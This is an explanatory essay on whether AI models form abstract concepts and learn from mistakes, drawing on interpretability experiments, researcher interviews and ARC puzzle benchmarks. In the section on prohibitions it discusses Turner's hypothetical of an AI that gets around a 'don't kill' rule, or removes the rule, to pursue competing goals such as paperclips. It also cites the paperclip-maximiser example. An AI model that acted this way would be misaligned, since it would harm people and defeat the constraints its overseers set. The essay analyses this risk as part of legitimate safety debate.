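To test this in the model itself, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar sentence about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", the capital of California, although the sentence still mentioned Dallas. When they suppressed the features for Dallas instead, it named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals. The part of the model that finds a capital therefore worked with whatever state the researchers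 supplied, which is close to what Marcus meant by a variable. It wasn't an exact match, because the researchers had to activate the new features more strongly when the replacement was not an American state.

The same method showed that the model sometimes plans ahead. Given the first line of a rhyming couplet that ended in "grab it", the model activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features and activated one for "green", the probability of the line's last word changed. They found such planning in about half of the poems they examined.

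Language provides another test of whether a concept is independent of its surface form, since a word and its translation may share no letters. Anthropic reports that some features of its Claude model are shared across English, French and Chinese. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses both shared and language-specific mechanisms, and that the shared ones are more prominent than in a smaller, less capable model. The comparison involves only two models, but the result is what the compression argument would predict if better prediction comes from sharing concepts.

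### Why changing a concept tells more than finding one

Researchers can often read a property from a network's activity even when the network does not use it. In the digit example, a classifier could read evenness from the layer with four separate units, although that layer had no general concept of evenness. A pattern that becomes active whenever Texas comes up might also be a by-product with no effect on the answer. If changing the pattern changes the answer as the researchers predicted, the pattern helps produce the answer.

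*Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) sets out three checks for features that seem to support reasoning in different languages. Activating the features should improve reasoning in a language with little training text, and suppressing them should impair it in a language with plenty. Interfering with randomly chosen features should not have the same effect. The last check matters because almost any large disturbance can change a model's answer. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar control on Llama and Qwen models, comparing the effects of changing patterns that seem to represent a concept with the effects of changing random ones.

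Researchers can also fool themselves by adjusting an intervention until it works. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) guards against this by fixing in advance which pattern to insert and how strongly. It also tests deleting the old concept and adding the new one separately, to distinguish their effects.

A concept should influence more than one kind of answer. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) tests this in models that answer questions about images. The researchers changed the model's internal representation of what an image showed, then asked about the thing itself and about something associated with it. In one case, the model's answer to a question about a capital changed from Ottawa to Canberra. The most effective method redirected nearly all the answers about the thing itself. A different method left the answer at Ottawa, so a failed intervention may only mean that the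 researchers used an unsuitable method.

A successful intervention doesn't prove a complete account of the mechanism either. A common score counts how often the altered network's output matches that of a simple model of the proposed mechanism. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that this score uses only the simple model's final output and ignores the steps that led to it. Two different mechanisms could therefore earn the same score. The Texas experiment is more convincing than a single match in output because several different changes each had the effect the proposed steps implied.

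### Languages invented for the test

Researchers can also test for abstraction without examining a network's internals, by using tasks where familiar word patterns lead to the wrong answer. Zimmerman and colleagues did this to test a strong version of the stochastic parrot claim, which says that patterns such as which words tend to occur together can explain everything a language model does. They described the rules of invented languages in plain English and gave no examples of correct output, so a model that only copied patterns from its context would have nothing to copy.

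The researchers tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and Qwen, running Qwen both with and without writing out its working first. None was among the strongest models of 2026. Llama was a base model, trained to continue text but not further trained to follow instructions. Each model had 50 independent attempts at each rule. The researchers also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 distinctive phrases from the tasks and found only one of them, in unrelated contexts.

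In the first group of tasks, the models wrote stories of about 20 sentences. The first request was for an ordinary story. The second also asked for an ordinary story but listed letter pairs that are rare in English. The third gave the same list as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If models merely repeat what they have just read, the second and third requests should produce similar numbers of rare pairs. Success meant that the third request produced clearly more than the second. The table shows the median share of rare pairs among all letter pairs in a story, after the researchers removed text that wasn't part of the story.

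| | Ordinary story | Ordinary story, rare pairs listed | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen, with working | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

Seeing the list had a small effect, but being told to use it had a far larger one. Qwen also succeeded without writing out its working. Llama did not, because the share of rare pairs was not reliably higher in its stories in the new language than in the ordinary stories it wrote after seeing the list.

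In the second group of tasks, the models had to add an extra, irrelevant verb, marked with the ending "-qw", next to each main verb. In a stricter version, the extra verb also had to be unrelated in meaning to the main verb. This goes against a strong pattern in ordinary text, where neighbouring verbs are usually related. All the models produced some of these verb pairs, and for every model the two verbs were less alike under the stricter rule, as the researchers had predicted. The models varied in how reliably they added the ending.

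The two hardest tasks required translating between two invented systems. One task combined about 15 rules, and "-qw" marked the past tense in its first system but the future in its second, so copying the ending would change the meaning. The other task combined about 17 rules, and its correct answer shared no characters with the request. The researchers compared each answer with an answer key and with random strings, and also looked for exact matches.

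On the first translation task, all the models came closer to the key than the random strings. A model could do this by following only a few of the 15 rules. On the second task, Qwen with working had a median similarity to the key of 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4o came next with 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0. Qwen with working sometimes matched the key exactly, which is much harder to explain by partial success or luck.

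Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that some abstraction exists in these models, but that this is not evidence of human-like understanding. Their results count against the strong parrot claim, because the correct answers looked nothing like ordinary text and made sense only given the instructions. The results don't answer the objection that a model's words aren't connected to anything outside text. The sharp drop on the second translation task also fits the earlier finding that learned skills weaken as a task's form becomes less familiar. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that a model may have learned an abstraction but be unable to use it apart from the words in which it learned it.

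### Labels, scattered units and fragments

Sceptics can object that "Texas" is a name researchers gave a feature after looking at examples, and the name may not fit. Lindsey and colleagues call some of their labels very rough interpretations. Networks may also learn concepts that people don't have. Freiesleben discusses evidence that image networks use fine textures that help predict the correct image label but mean nothing to a person. Any human word for such a feature would be misleading.

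The reply is that researchers can test a label by checking predictions based on it. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels before they measured the effects of changing the features, and when they replaced the "Texas" feature with the "California" one, the model named California's capital. That doesn't show that the feature covers everything people mean by California. According to Freiesleben, the philosopher Boge argues that networks form only stand-ins for concepts, which function as concepts in certain contexts but lack their relations to other concepts. Questions about associated things, such as the one about Ottawa and Canberra, test some of those relations, but a few correct answers cannot establish all of them.

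A second objection is that concepts don't seem to be located in single units. Some early work looked for units that each stood for one concept, but Freiesleben finds the evidence for them very weak, since such units often respond only loosely to the concept and don't have the effect on the network's output that the concept should have. Most units in a language model also have several unrelated functions. However, a network can represent a concept across many units, although this makes the concept harder to find. Wang and colleagues define an abstract representation by the direction in which activity changes, and that direction may involve every unit in the layer. The network that learned to add used hundreds of units for its five circles, and this didn't make its method less general.

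Kumar and colleagues raise a more serious objection, because they argue that a network's concepts can be unsound even when all its answers are right. They call the disorder in their copied skull a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means the network has several disconnected pieces where one concept would do. "Entangled" means things that should be independent affect each other, as when changing a person's hair colour in a generated picture also changes the leaves in the background. They compare such a network to badly written software, in which a programmer has copied the same instructions into many places instead of writing them once.

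They hypothesize that ordinary training towards a fixed goal tends to produce this disorder. If a network had one mechanism for arithmetic in calculus and another for arithmetic in physics, improving the first would not improve the second. They expect the damage to be worst where training examples are sparse, because a network there most needs principles learned elsewhere. Similarly, learning from a burn on the stove might not change a separate fragment that handles kettles.

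*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that two networks may agree on everything researchers observe but respond differently to an intervention, so correct answers can't rule out fractured concepts. Interventions can reveal both concepts and fragments, and in large models they have revealed some of each. Features that serve three languages are hard to reconcile with complete fracture, since a fully fractured model would represent Texas separately for each language. But Claude 3.5 Haiku also has mechanisms that work in only one language, and it used a shortcut to reach the answer "Austin" alongside its two-step route.

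Kumar and colleagues base their hypothesis mainly on the small picture-drawing networks, and they acknowledge that other ways of using the same training algorithm might produce much less disorder. For large models, Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave a satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are among its successes. Well-organised mechanisms may be easier to trace than fragmented ones, so the published cases could make the model look tidier than it is.

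## Two views on whether feedback teaches lasting avoidance

A robot with a sound concept of hot things could still touch the stove again if it retains nothing from the first burn. Some leading researchers think current systems cannot learn from their mistakes as people do. Others think learning from consequences is the right method, but developers stop it too early.

### The case that models don't learn from mistakes

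Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave an example in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*). A user asks a model to fix a bug in a program. The model apologises, fixes the bug and introduces a second one. When the user points this out, the model apologises again and brings back the first bug, and it can go on alternating between the two.

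In a short session, both complaints are still in the model's context when it repeats the mistake, so lost memory doesn't explain the failure.

Sutskever offered two possible explanations. One is that reinforcement learning may make models focus so narrowly on the immediate goal that they miss basic things outside it. The other concerns how developers choose training tasks. In pre-training, when a model learns to predict text, developers use as much text as they can get and hardly need to select it. For reinforcement learning they have to design specific tasks, and Sutskever suspects that they take ideas from the tests they want the next model to do well on. If the model also generalises poorly, it will do well on those tests and much worse at ordinary work.

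He compared such a model to a student who practises for programming contests for 10,000 hours. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, because she needed less drilling.

Patel thought developers could remedy this by training on a wider range of tasks or by looking for a method that makes practice on one task improve performance on others. Sutskever thinks poor generalisation is the deeper problem. He argued from anecdotes and analogies about the models of late 2025 and gave no figures for how often the two-bug loop occurs.

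Sutskever also described why models learn slowly from feedback. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it receives a score, and training then applies that score to every step. If the score is low, training discourages the sensible steps as much as the bad one. A value function would help by estimating how well the model is doing before it finishes the task. Similarly, a chess player who loses a piece can tell that the last move was bad without finishing the game. But Sutskever expects a value function only to speed up learning, not to fix the poor generalisation.

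Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 before leaving the company, argues in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes* that a model has no good way to "update its beliefs and its internal knowledge based on failure". He also says that training is fragile, while human learning tends to correct itself. Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI* (2026) summarises the podcast in which he made these comments. According to Tworek, models can prove new theorems, but when one gets stuck, pasting in error messages or encouraging it often doesn't help.

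Tworek has since co-founded a company, Core Automation, to build a different kind of system. *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports his argument more fully. When a released model fails at something new, its developers collect examples of the failure, add them to the training data and release another version. Tworek says this means the laboratory does the learning, rather than the model. He finds both existing ways for a model to learn after release inadequate. It can learn from its context, but the context soon fills up, and further training needs a lot of data and risks catastrophic forgetting. He wants a network with a built-in method for learning from a few experiences while it works.

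Tworek's claim is stronger when applied to lasting change than to learning of any kind. As Patel pointed out in a different interview, a model working on a mathematics problem may detect an error in its approach and try another. Failures can also be informative enough to train on. AIhub's *Learning from failure to tackle extremely hard problems* (2025) describes a method that trains a separate network only on failed attempts, so that it learns what they have in common before anyone pays for another attempt, such as a clinical trial. But this network is a special-purpose tool, and Tworek wants the model itself to be able to learn from failure.

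### Learning from a stream of experience

David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, think that AI systems need far more experience of the consequences of their actions. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they point out that a language model usually answers a question and carries little or nothing over to the next conversation. An animal experiences one continuous stream of actions and observations, so what happens to it this year can change what it does years later.

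They propose agents that learn throughout such a stream and act on the world directly instead of mainly through conversation. The agents would plan by predicting the effects of their actions, and their rewards would come from what actually happens. For a cake recipe, the reward could come from someone who has eaten the cake, instead of from an expert's opinion of the recipe before anyone has baked it.

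Silver and Sutton's main evidence comes from mathematics and games. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system, started with about 100,000 proofs based on human work and generated 100 million more by trial and error. They acknowledge that earlier systems of this kind did not progress from simulations with precise rewards to open-ended problems. They think this is now possible with agents that can use computers and reason about such problems.

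Such an agent could also learn from harm by changing its behaviour when it noticed that it was causing distress, and people's complaints could correct a badly chosen reward. Silver and Sutton suggest that, in the well-known example of a system that maximises paperclip production, signs of human concern could alter the reward before the system used up the Earth's resources. They add that nothing guarantees perfect results. The correction works only if people notice the harm in time and the first mistake isn't already a disaster.

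Sutton largely agrees with Sutskever and Tworek about language models. In *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), he told Patel that these models predict what a person would say rather than what the world will do, and that they don't change when something unexpected happens. He also criticises how networks learn in general. "Gradient descent will not make you generalize well," he said, because it only finds a solution to the problems in the training data. If several solutions fit, gradient descent doesn't favour the one that will work elsewhere. When a network does generalise well, he credits the researchers who kept adjusting it until it did.

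This leaves a gap in the argument for learning from experience. More experience gives an agent more burns to learn from, but by Sutton's own account, nothing in gradient descent ensures that an agent burned by a stove will also learn to avoid a hot kettle.

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed propose a remedy for a related problem, catastrophic forgetting. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, Javed says that updating a whole model on one new example damages what it already knows. Sutton calls this "totally curable". He would give every weight its own step size, so that the basic training rule becomes

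wᵢ ← wᵢ − ηᵢ · ∂L/∂wᵢ

where i picks out one weight and ηᵢ is the step size for that weight alone. The network would learn the step sizes too. Most would be tiny, so a new example would change only the weights that needed to change. Sutton would also keep adding new units with random weights, because training gradually uses up the variety a network starts with. Javed thinks developers would have to train a new model from the beginning this way. The two men have founded a company, Oak Lab, and hope to combine these methods within a couple of years, so the cure is still a research plan.

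Silver has also founded a company. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that the company aims to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence". Sutskever, Tworek, Silver and Sutton therefore all have a commercial interest in the claim that today's leading method isn't enough.

Tworek and Sutton may disagree less than they seem to. Tworek objects that reinforcement learning is only one way to learn from experience. A footballer improves by kicking a ball and seeing where it goes, but a mathematics student may grasp an idea by reading and thinking, without any reward. Sutton told Patel that reward is only a small part of what an agent learns from, since everything it senses can improve its predictions of what its actions will do. On either view, a robot might learn that a kettle is dangerous by watching what boiling water does to something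 else.

### Whether a learned "don't" stays local

Even if a system keeps learning, penalties may teach it less than rewards do. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues this in *Positive values seem more robust and lasting than prohibitions*. He imagines developers training an AI on realistic situations in which it could kill people and penalizing it whenever it does. If the AI learns the rule "if about to kill someone, don't", Turner still expects the rule to be fragile.

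Turner contrasts prohibitions with a baby's liking for juice. The baby first learns to drink juice in front of her. Later she happens to turn her head, sees juice and drinks it, so she learns to turn towards juice. Later still she wanders across a room and finds some, so she learns to go and get it. Each success extends the habit to an earlier point, until she can plan ahead for juice. A prohibition doesn't grow like this, because when it works, nothing happens. The agent may get a slight boost from avoiding a penalty it expected, but the rule, which Turner calls "stubby", doesn't lead it into new situations where it could learn more.

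Turner gives no formula, but Q-learning shows the same asymmetry, because a reward raises the estimates for earlier choices while a penalty affects only the last one. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a reward of 10 for drinking juice, the estimate for the move that brings juice within reach rises towards 9, and the estimate for the move before that towards 8.1. If touching a stove gives a reward of −10 and walking past it gives 0, the estimate for entering the kitchen stays at 0, because the update uses only the best action in the next state, which is walking past.

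This result depends on the learning rule. In Q-learning, the estimate stays at 0 even if the robot sometimes touches the stove at random. Some other rules average over the agent's actual actions, including random ones. Under such a rule, if the robot accidentally touches the stove one time in ten, being next to it is worth −1, so the robot has a reason to keep its distance. The penalty can then affect earlier choices, as long as the robot still sometimes touches the stove.

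Turner next argues that the agent will find a way around the rule to pursue its other goals. If it wants paperclips and people are in the way, it may choose a plan that leads to deaths but has no step it represents as killing, so the rule will never apply. It might even find a plan that removes the rule. This argument assumes that the agent is a capable planner with strong competing goals, and that the rule depends on recognising a killing as such. The broader the agent's concept of killing, the harder the rule would be to get around. Turner concludes that developers should instead train an AI to want to protect and help people, since that goal can grow as the taste for juice did. He says the argument rests on his current guesses and intuitions.

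A commenter called tailcalled argues in reply that an agent learns from feedback only while its choices still affect the outcome. An agent that can easily avoid killing always gets the same result, so it has nothing more to learn. The same can happen with rewards. Someone who always carries a juice dispenser has nothing more to learn about finding juice, and neither does someone in a desert with no juice.

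Another commenter compares drinking juice with avoiding mouldy food. People are drinking juice in few situations and not eating mould in a great many, so getting juice usually takes more planning than avoiding mould. Avoiding mould can take planning too, such as throwing out old food and buying fresh ingredients. The commenter suggests that "don't kill" would also become sophisticated in a world where it was very easy to kill people by accident. Turner agrees that it would become more sophisticated, but still senses a difference that he can't quite put into words.

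A third objection is that the line between reward and penalty is arbitrary. An agent should choose the same way between +10 and 0 as between 0 and −10, because the gap is equal. Turner replies that this holds only for an agent that already behaves optimally. During learning, a reward strengthens whatever produced the action and a penalty weakens it, so the two can produce different habits. The objector also found that the two cases differ in earlier choices, since an agent has a reason to seek out a choice that offers a reward and to avoid one that offers only penalties.

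A prohibition may also be useful without growing. In *Learning from Failure*, a section of *The Society of Mind*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky described mental "censors" that rule out methods that have failed before. Censors don't provide an alternative, but they stop a person from repeating old mistakes. Nor is such learning necessarily local, since Minsky thought it could even fill a mind with taboos its owner doesn't know about.

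One of Turner's readers recalled learning as a child that people stop believing a liar. Stories and reflection on how lies go wrong later helped turn that lesson into a nearly absolute rule against lying. If the memory is accurate, a person who understands the reason for a prohibition can apply it to many situations without a new penalty each time.

### The points in dispute

The two views differ on whether avoidance survives later training. Tworek thinks present methods make developers choose between making lessons last and keeping a network's existing skills, while Sutton thinks better algorithms can preserve both. Researchers can test this by teaching an agent to avoid a catastrophe, training it further and checking whether it still avoids the catastrophe.

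They also differ over whether avoidance extends to new cases. Silver and Sutton expect an agent to respond to human distress in general. Sutskever doubts that today's models generalise well enough, and Turner's argument implies that a prohibition will cover little beyond the situations used in training. Experiments that penalise language models for one behaviour and then measure changes in others provide direct evidence on this.

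It is less clear whether a lesson must be stored in the weights. When an interviewer mentioned that chatbots keep memories about their users, Sutton answered that "their weights never change". But his essay with Silver also counts adaptation in context as learning. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a discussion of his interview with Patel, includes the reply that a whole system can learn continually even if the language model inside it stays fixed. An agent that reliably consults its notes would be such a system. Javed answers that context is useful but a model must also be able to change its weights. He says that models from the coding company Cursor already do this, but only by pooling data from many users, so no single user can teach their own copy something specific.

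Finally, it is unclear whether animals do better. Sutskever says teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours because they can sense how badly they are doing. He argues that evolution may have prepared people for seeing and moving, but hardly for mathematics or programming, which they also learn well. He infers that people may have a better way of learning. Sutton believes that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. But both men are talking mainly about how animals and people acquire skills, such as a squirrel getting past obstacles to reach a bird feeder. Animals and people may learn to avoid harm in a different way.

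## Do learned abstractions carry over to unfamiliar problems?

To test how well models generalise, researchers need problems whose answers aren't in the training data. Much of the evidence comes from a series of puzzles made of small coloured grids. The best models' scores on these puzzles rose sharply during 2026.

### Puzzles meant to rule out recall

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of 1,000 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. An answer counts only if every cell has the right colour.

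In one puzzle of this kind, the first grid of each pair contains several coloured objects. The second grid is the same except that the top and bottom objects are missing. The solver then gets a grid with different objects and has to remove the top and bottom ones. A person who sees the rule can apply it to any number of objects of any size, shape or colour.

This puzzle requires only the ideas of an object, a top and a bottom. Chollet limited ARC to basic knowledge of this sort, such as counting and simple geometry, which he regards as close to innate in people. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answer to one doesn't solve another. Each also comes with only a few examples, which aren't enough for a program that needs a lot of data to find a statistical pattern.

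Two people who tried the private test puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the annual competition. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, scored about 20% with a program that tried huge numbers of ready-made operations. Language models also did badly until late 2024, when a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 88%.

By then, even a new puzzle might have been fairly familiar to a model. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the tests, explains that a developer can ask a model to invent puzzles in the same style, solve them and check the solutions, then train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, almost any test puzzle will resemble something the model has practised.

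The Foundation believes this has happened, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence is a test in which Google's Gemini 3 received a puzzle as rows of numbers, with no mention of ARC or of what the numbers stood for. The model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses. This shows that the model had learned the format well, but not that it had memorised any solutions. Like Lake and Baroni's network, it may have been solving new puzzles of a kind it had been trained on.

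A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. Its puzzles take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the originals, and at least two untrained people solved each one. Machines soon did well on it too. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November 2026.

### The rules behind correct answers

A correct grid doesn't show how the solver found it. ConceptARC, a simpler set of puzzles that Arseny Moskvichev and colleagues published in 2023, makes this easier to find out. It covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different", with ten puzzles per concept and three test grids per puzzle, for a total of 480 test grids. A solver who understands a concept should be able to solve puzzles that use it in quite different ways.

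In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for both the answer and the rule that produced it. The models received each grid as rows of numbers from 0 to 9, one number for each colour. The researchers classified each rule as the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong. They did the same with rules that people had written in the 2023 study.

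For the puzzle with the missing objects, Claude gave the intended rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by colour number and remove the first two. This rule happened to fit all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. The colour numbers are arbitrary labels, so no rule should depend on which is larger. o3 proposed removing all the smallest objects, which didn't fit the examples.

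A wrong rule can also produce the right answer. In another puzzle, the solver has to pick the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appear least often, sort them by number and return the second smallest. With the colours 2, 5 and 8 in that order, this correctly gives 5. If the order were 5, 2, 8, the rule would still give 5, although 2 would be in the middle. Claude's answer to the test grid was correct, so an ordinary score would count it as a success.

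| | Correct grids | Correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |

o3 was slightly more accurate than people. But more than a quarter of its correct answers came with a rule that didn't capture the concept the puzzle was testing, about four times the share for people. The models' rules also mentioned cells, rows and numbers more often than people's did, and objects and shapes less often.

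The comparison with people is less certain than the table suggests. For about 19% of people's correct answers, the rule they gave was unclear or missing, so the researchers couldn't classify it. If all of those rules had been unintended or wrong, the human share of such rules would be about 26%, close to that of the worst models. People also saw pictures, where colours have no numbers to sort by. Nobody has tested whether people given rows of numbers would take the same shortcuts.

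When the models received pictures instead, their accuracy fell sharply. Even with tools for analysing images, o3 got only 29.2% of the grids right and Gemini 5.8%. Yet o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the grids and Gemini for 23.5%. The models often misjudged the size of a grid, so they could find the right rule and still give a wrong answer. Accuracy therefore overstated the models' ability to abstract when they worked from numbers and understated it when they worked from pictures.

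A model may not have used the rule it states to reach its answer. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule matched the grid in over 90% of the cases they checked, but several rules can produce the same grid. Interfering with the network, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas and California, would give stronger evidence of which rule the model used. The models were also inconsistent. When Beger and colleagues ran a sample of puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same category every time on only a little over half of them.

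### A hundred puzzles for each concept

ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on it. Each puzzle also has only three test grids, which a model can solve by luck or with an incomplete rule. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) addressed both problems with a program that generates new puzzles. The resulting benchmark, ConceptARC-100, has 100 puzzles for each of the 16 concepts, or 1,600 in total. Each puzzle gives three examples and ten test grids. The researchers checked every puzzle by hand to make sure the examples determined the rule.

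The best model tested, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.48% of the grids right. It solved all ten grids on 23.17% of the puzzles, none on about 7%, and some but not all on the remaining 70%, although the same rule applied to all ten. If it had either found the rule or missed it completely on each puzzle, it would have solved all ten grids on about 63% of the puzzles and none on the rest. The mixed results may mean that its rules were often partial, or that it had the right rule and made mistakes in applying it.

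The model did best when a puzzle depended on position. It got 83% of the grids right for "centre" and 73% for "above and below", but only 40% for "order", 36% for "same and different" and 33% for "count". The last three require comparing or counting objects. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the low score for counting may partly be due to the unusual way their puzzles display the count, as coloured stripes laid over the grid.

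They also trained a much smaller network from scratch on the examples. With three examples per puzzle, it solved all ten test grids on only 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so on 58.3%, far more than Qwen. The comparison with Qwen is uneven because the small network adjusted its weights to these puzzles, while Qwen only read three examples in its context. But as with "jump" in the SCAN experiment, the network could learn the rule once it had more examples than a person would need.

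To see what the models had abstracted, the researchers recorded Qwen's internal activity just after it had read a puzzle's three examples. They measured how often two puzzles with something in common produced more similar activity than two puzzles without it. Chance would give 50%. In the layer with the clearest grouping, the figure was 73.4% for puzzles that shared an operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, and 64.5% for puzzles that shared one of the 16 concepts. Comparing only puzzles that looked alike barely changed the figure for operations, so appearance alone doesn't explain that grouping.

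The network thus had some general representation of moving an object, whether the puzzle was about "inside and outside" or "above and below". The figure was only 57.7% for how a puzzle picks out the objects to move, which the network's activity reflected much less clearly. In many of these puzzles, the concept determines that choice, as when the solver has to recolour the objects inside a box and leave the others alone. A robot with the same weakness might represent "keep away" better than which things to keep away from. However, the researchers didn't alter the activity to see whether the answers changed, so the model may not use these groupings.

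The study tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best commercial models do much better on similar puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize lists a later Qwen model of the same size at 42.4%, less than half GPT-6.2's score. It is therefore an open question whether the strongest models also apply a rule to some grids but not to others.

### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation replaced the still grids with ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 simple games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions on what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine ideas from earlier levels, so understanding one level should help the player with the next.

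The designers also had a test for novelty, similar to Freeborn's measure of compression. They asked whether one program could solve two games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. If it could, the games probably shared too much. They avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols such as keys, so that general knowledge would help as little as possible.

A player's score depends on how many actions each level takes. The Foundation tested the games on about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A model scores 100% if it completes every level without exceeding the baseline. People can solve all the games, but a typical person scores below 100%. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

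When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best models scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 recordings of two models released soon afterwards, GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%. Other AI models reviewed the recordings first, and people checked the findings.

The models' most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a pattern. Opus noticed within six moves that one key turned the container and another used the paint, but it never worked out that it had to use them together. The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as the arcade game *Breakout*, much as the models in the riddle study looked for a trick that wasn't there.

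Winning a level could also strengthen a false theory. In another game, Opus completed the first level in 37 actions on the theory that clicking teleported its character. The theory was wrong, but the level was easy enough to win anyway. The second level required pushing objects and matching their shapes, but Opus kept to a version of its theory and never recovered.

Scores then rose quickly. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and two weeks later ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2% for that model. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Foundation's standard set-up and 99.9% in one that kept its reasoning from move to move (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). In a run that kept its reasoning and scored 98.6%, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average.

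The Foundation had expected that models might learn to win but would need far more exploration than people. Astra didn't need that much, and its notes suggest why. Astra recorded the positions of objects, the rules and its plans in its own shorthand, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". A model that can state a game's rules this exactly can plan several moves ahead instead of relying on trial and error.

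### Forming a rule and keeping it

With the same weights, the model scored 37 points more when it could keep its reasoning. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. In the standard set-up at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every action and could see only its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew too long, the oldest part was deleted too. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, and the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

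According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted such settings as fair if they are available to every customer, but he objects to any built specifically for the benchmark. The Foundation now publishes results from both its own standard set-up and one that uses each company's tools for managing context.

The gap has persisted in newer models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results that the Foundation announced in December for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

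| | Standard set-up | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score in the standard set-up, at 81.2%.

These models seem to have more trouble keeping a rule than finding one. Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort support this. When it kept its reasoning between moves, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level, even with extended reasoning switched off. In the standard set-up, where it had to work out the game again on each move, its scores depended much more on effort, ranging from 17.5% to 62.7%, with the best score at the highest setting.

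Memory wasn't the only problem for earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% even when it could remember its reasoning. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, made the same model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happened, and use the program to plan. This raised the score on the public games to about 95% without changing the model's weights. They gave Sol a second try, at higher effort, on any game where it scored below 80, and kept the better result. Even so, most of the improvement came after the memory problem was fixed. Sol could evidently find the rules, but it didn't reliably test its ideas unless it was made to. Such testing would also have shown, before the second level, that Opus's theory about teleporting was wrong.

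The lower scores reflect, at least partly, a weakness in the models. The standard set-up lets a model choose what notes to keep, so a model that loses a rule has failed to write it down well enough. The Foundation thinks a system with human-level general intelligence should be able to win under these conditions. Many agents in practical use depend on the same skill, because they have to pass on what they learn through notes.

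Astra's results are strong evidence that a model can form a new rule from a few experiences and apply it on later levels. But Astra learned each game only in its context window, so the results are evidence of retention only within a single game.

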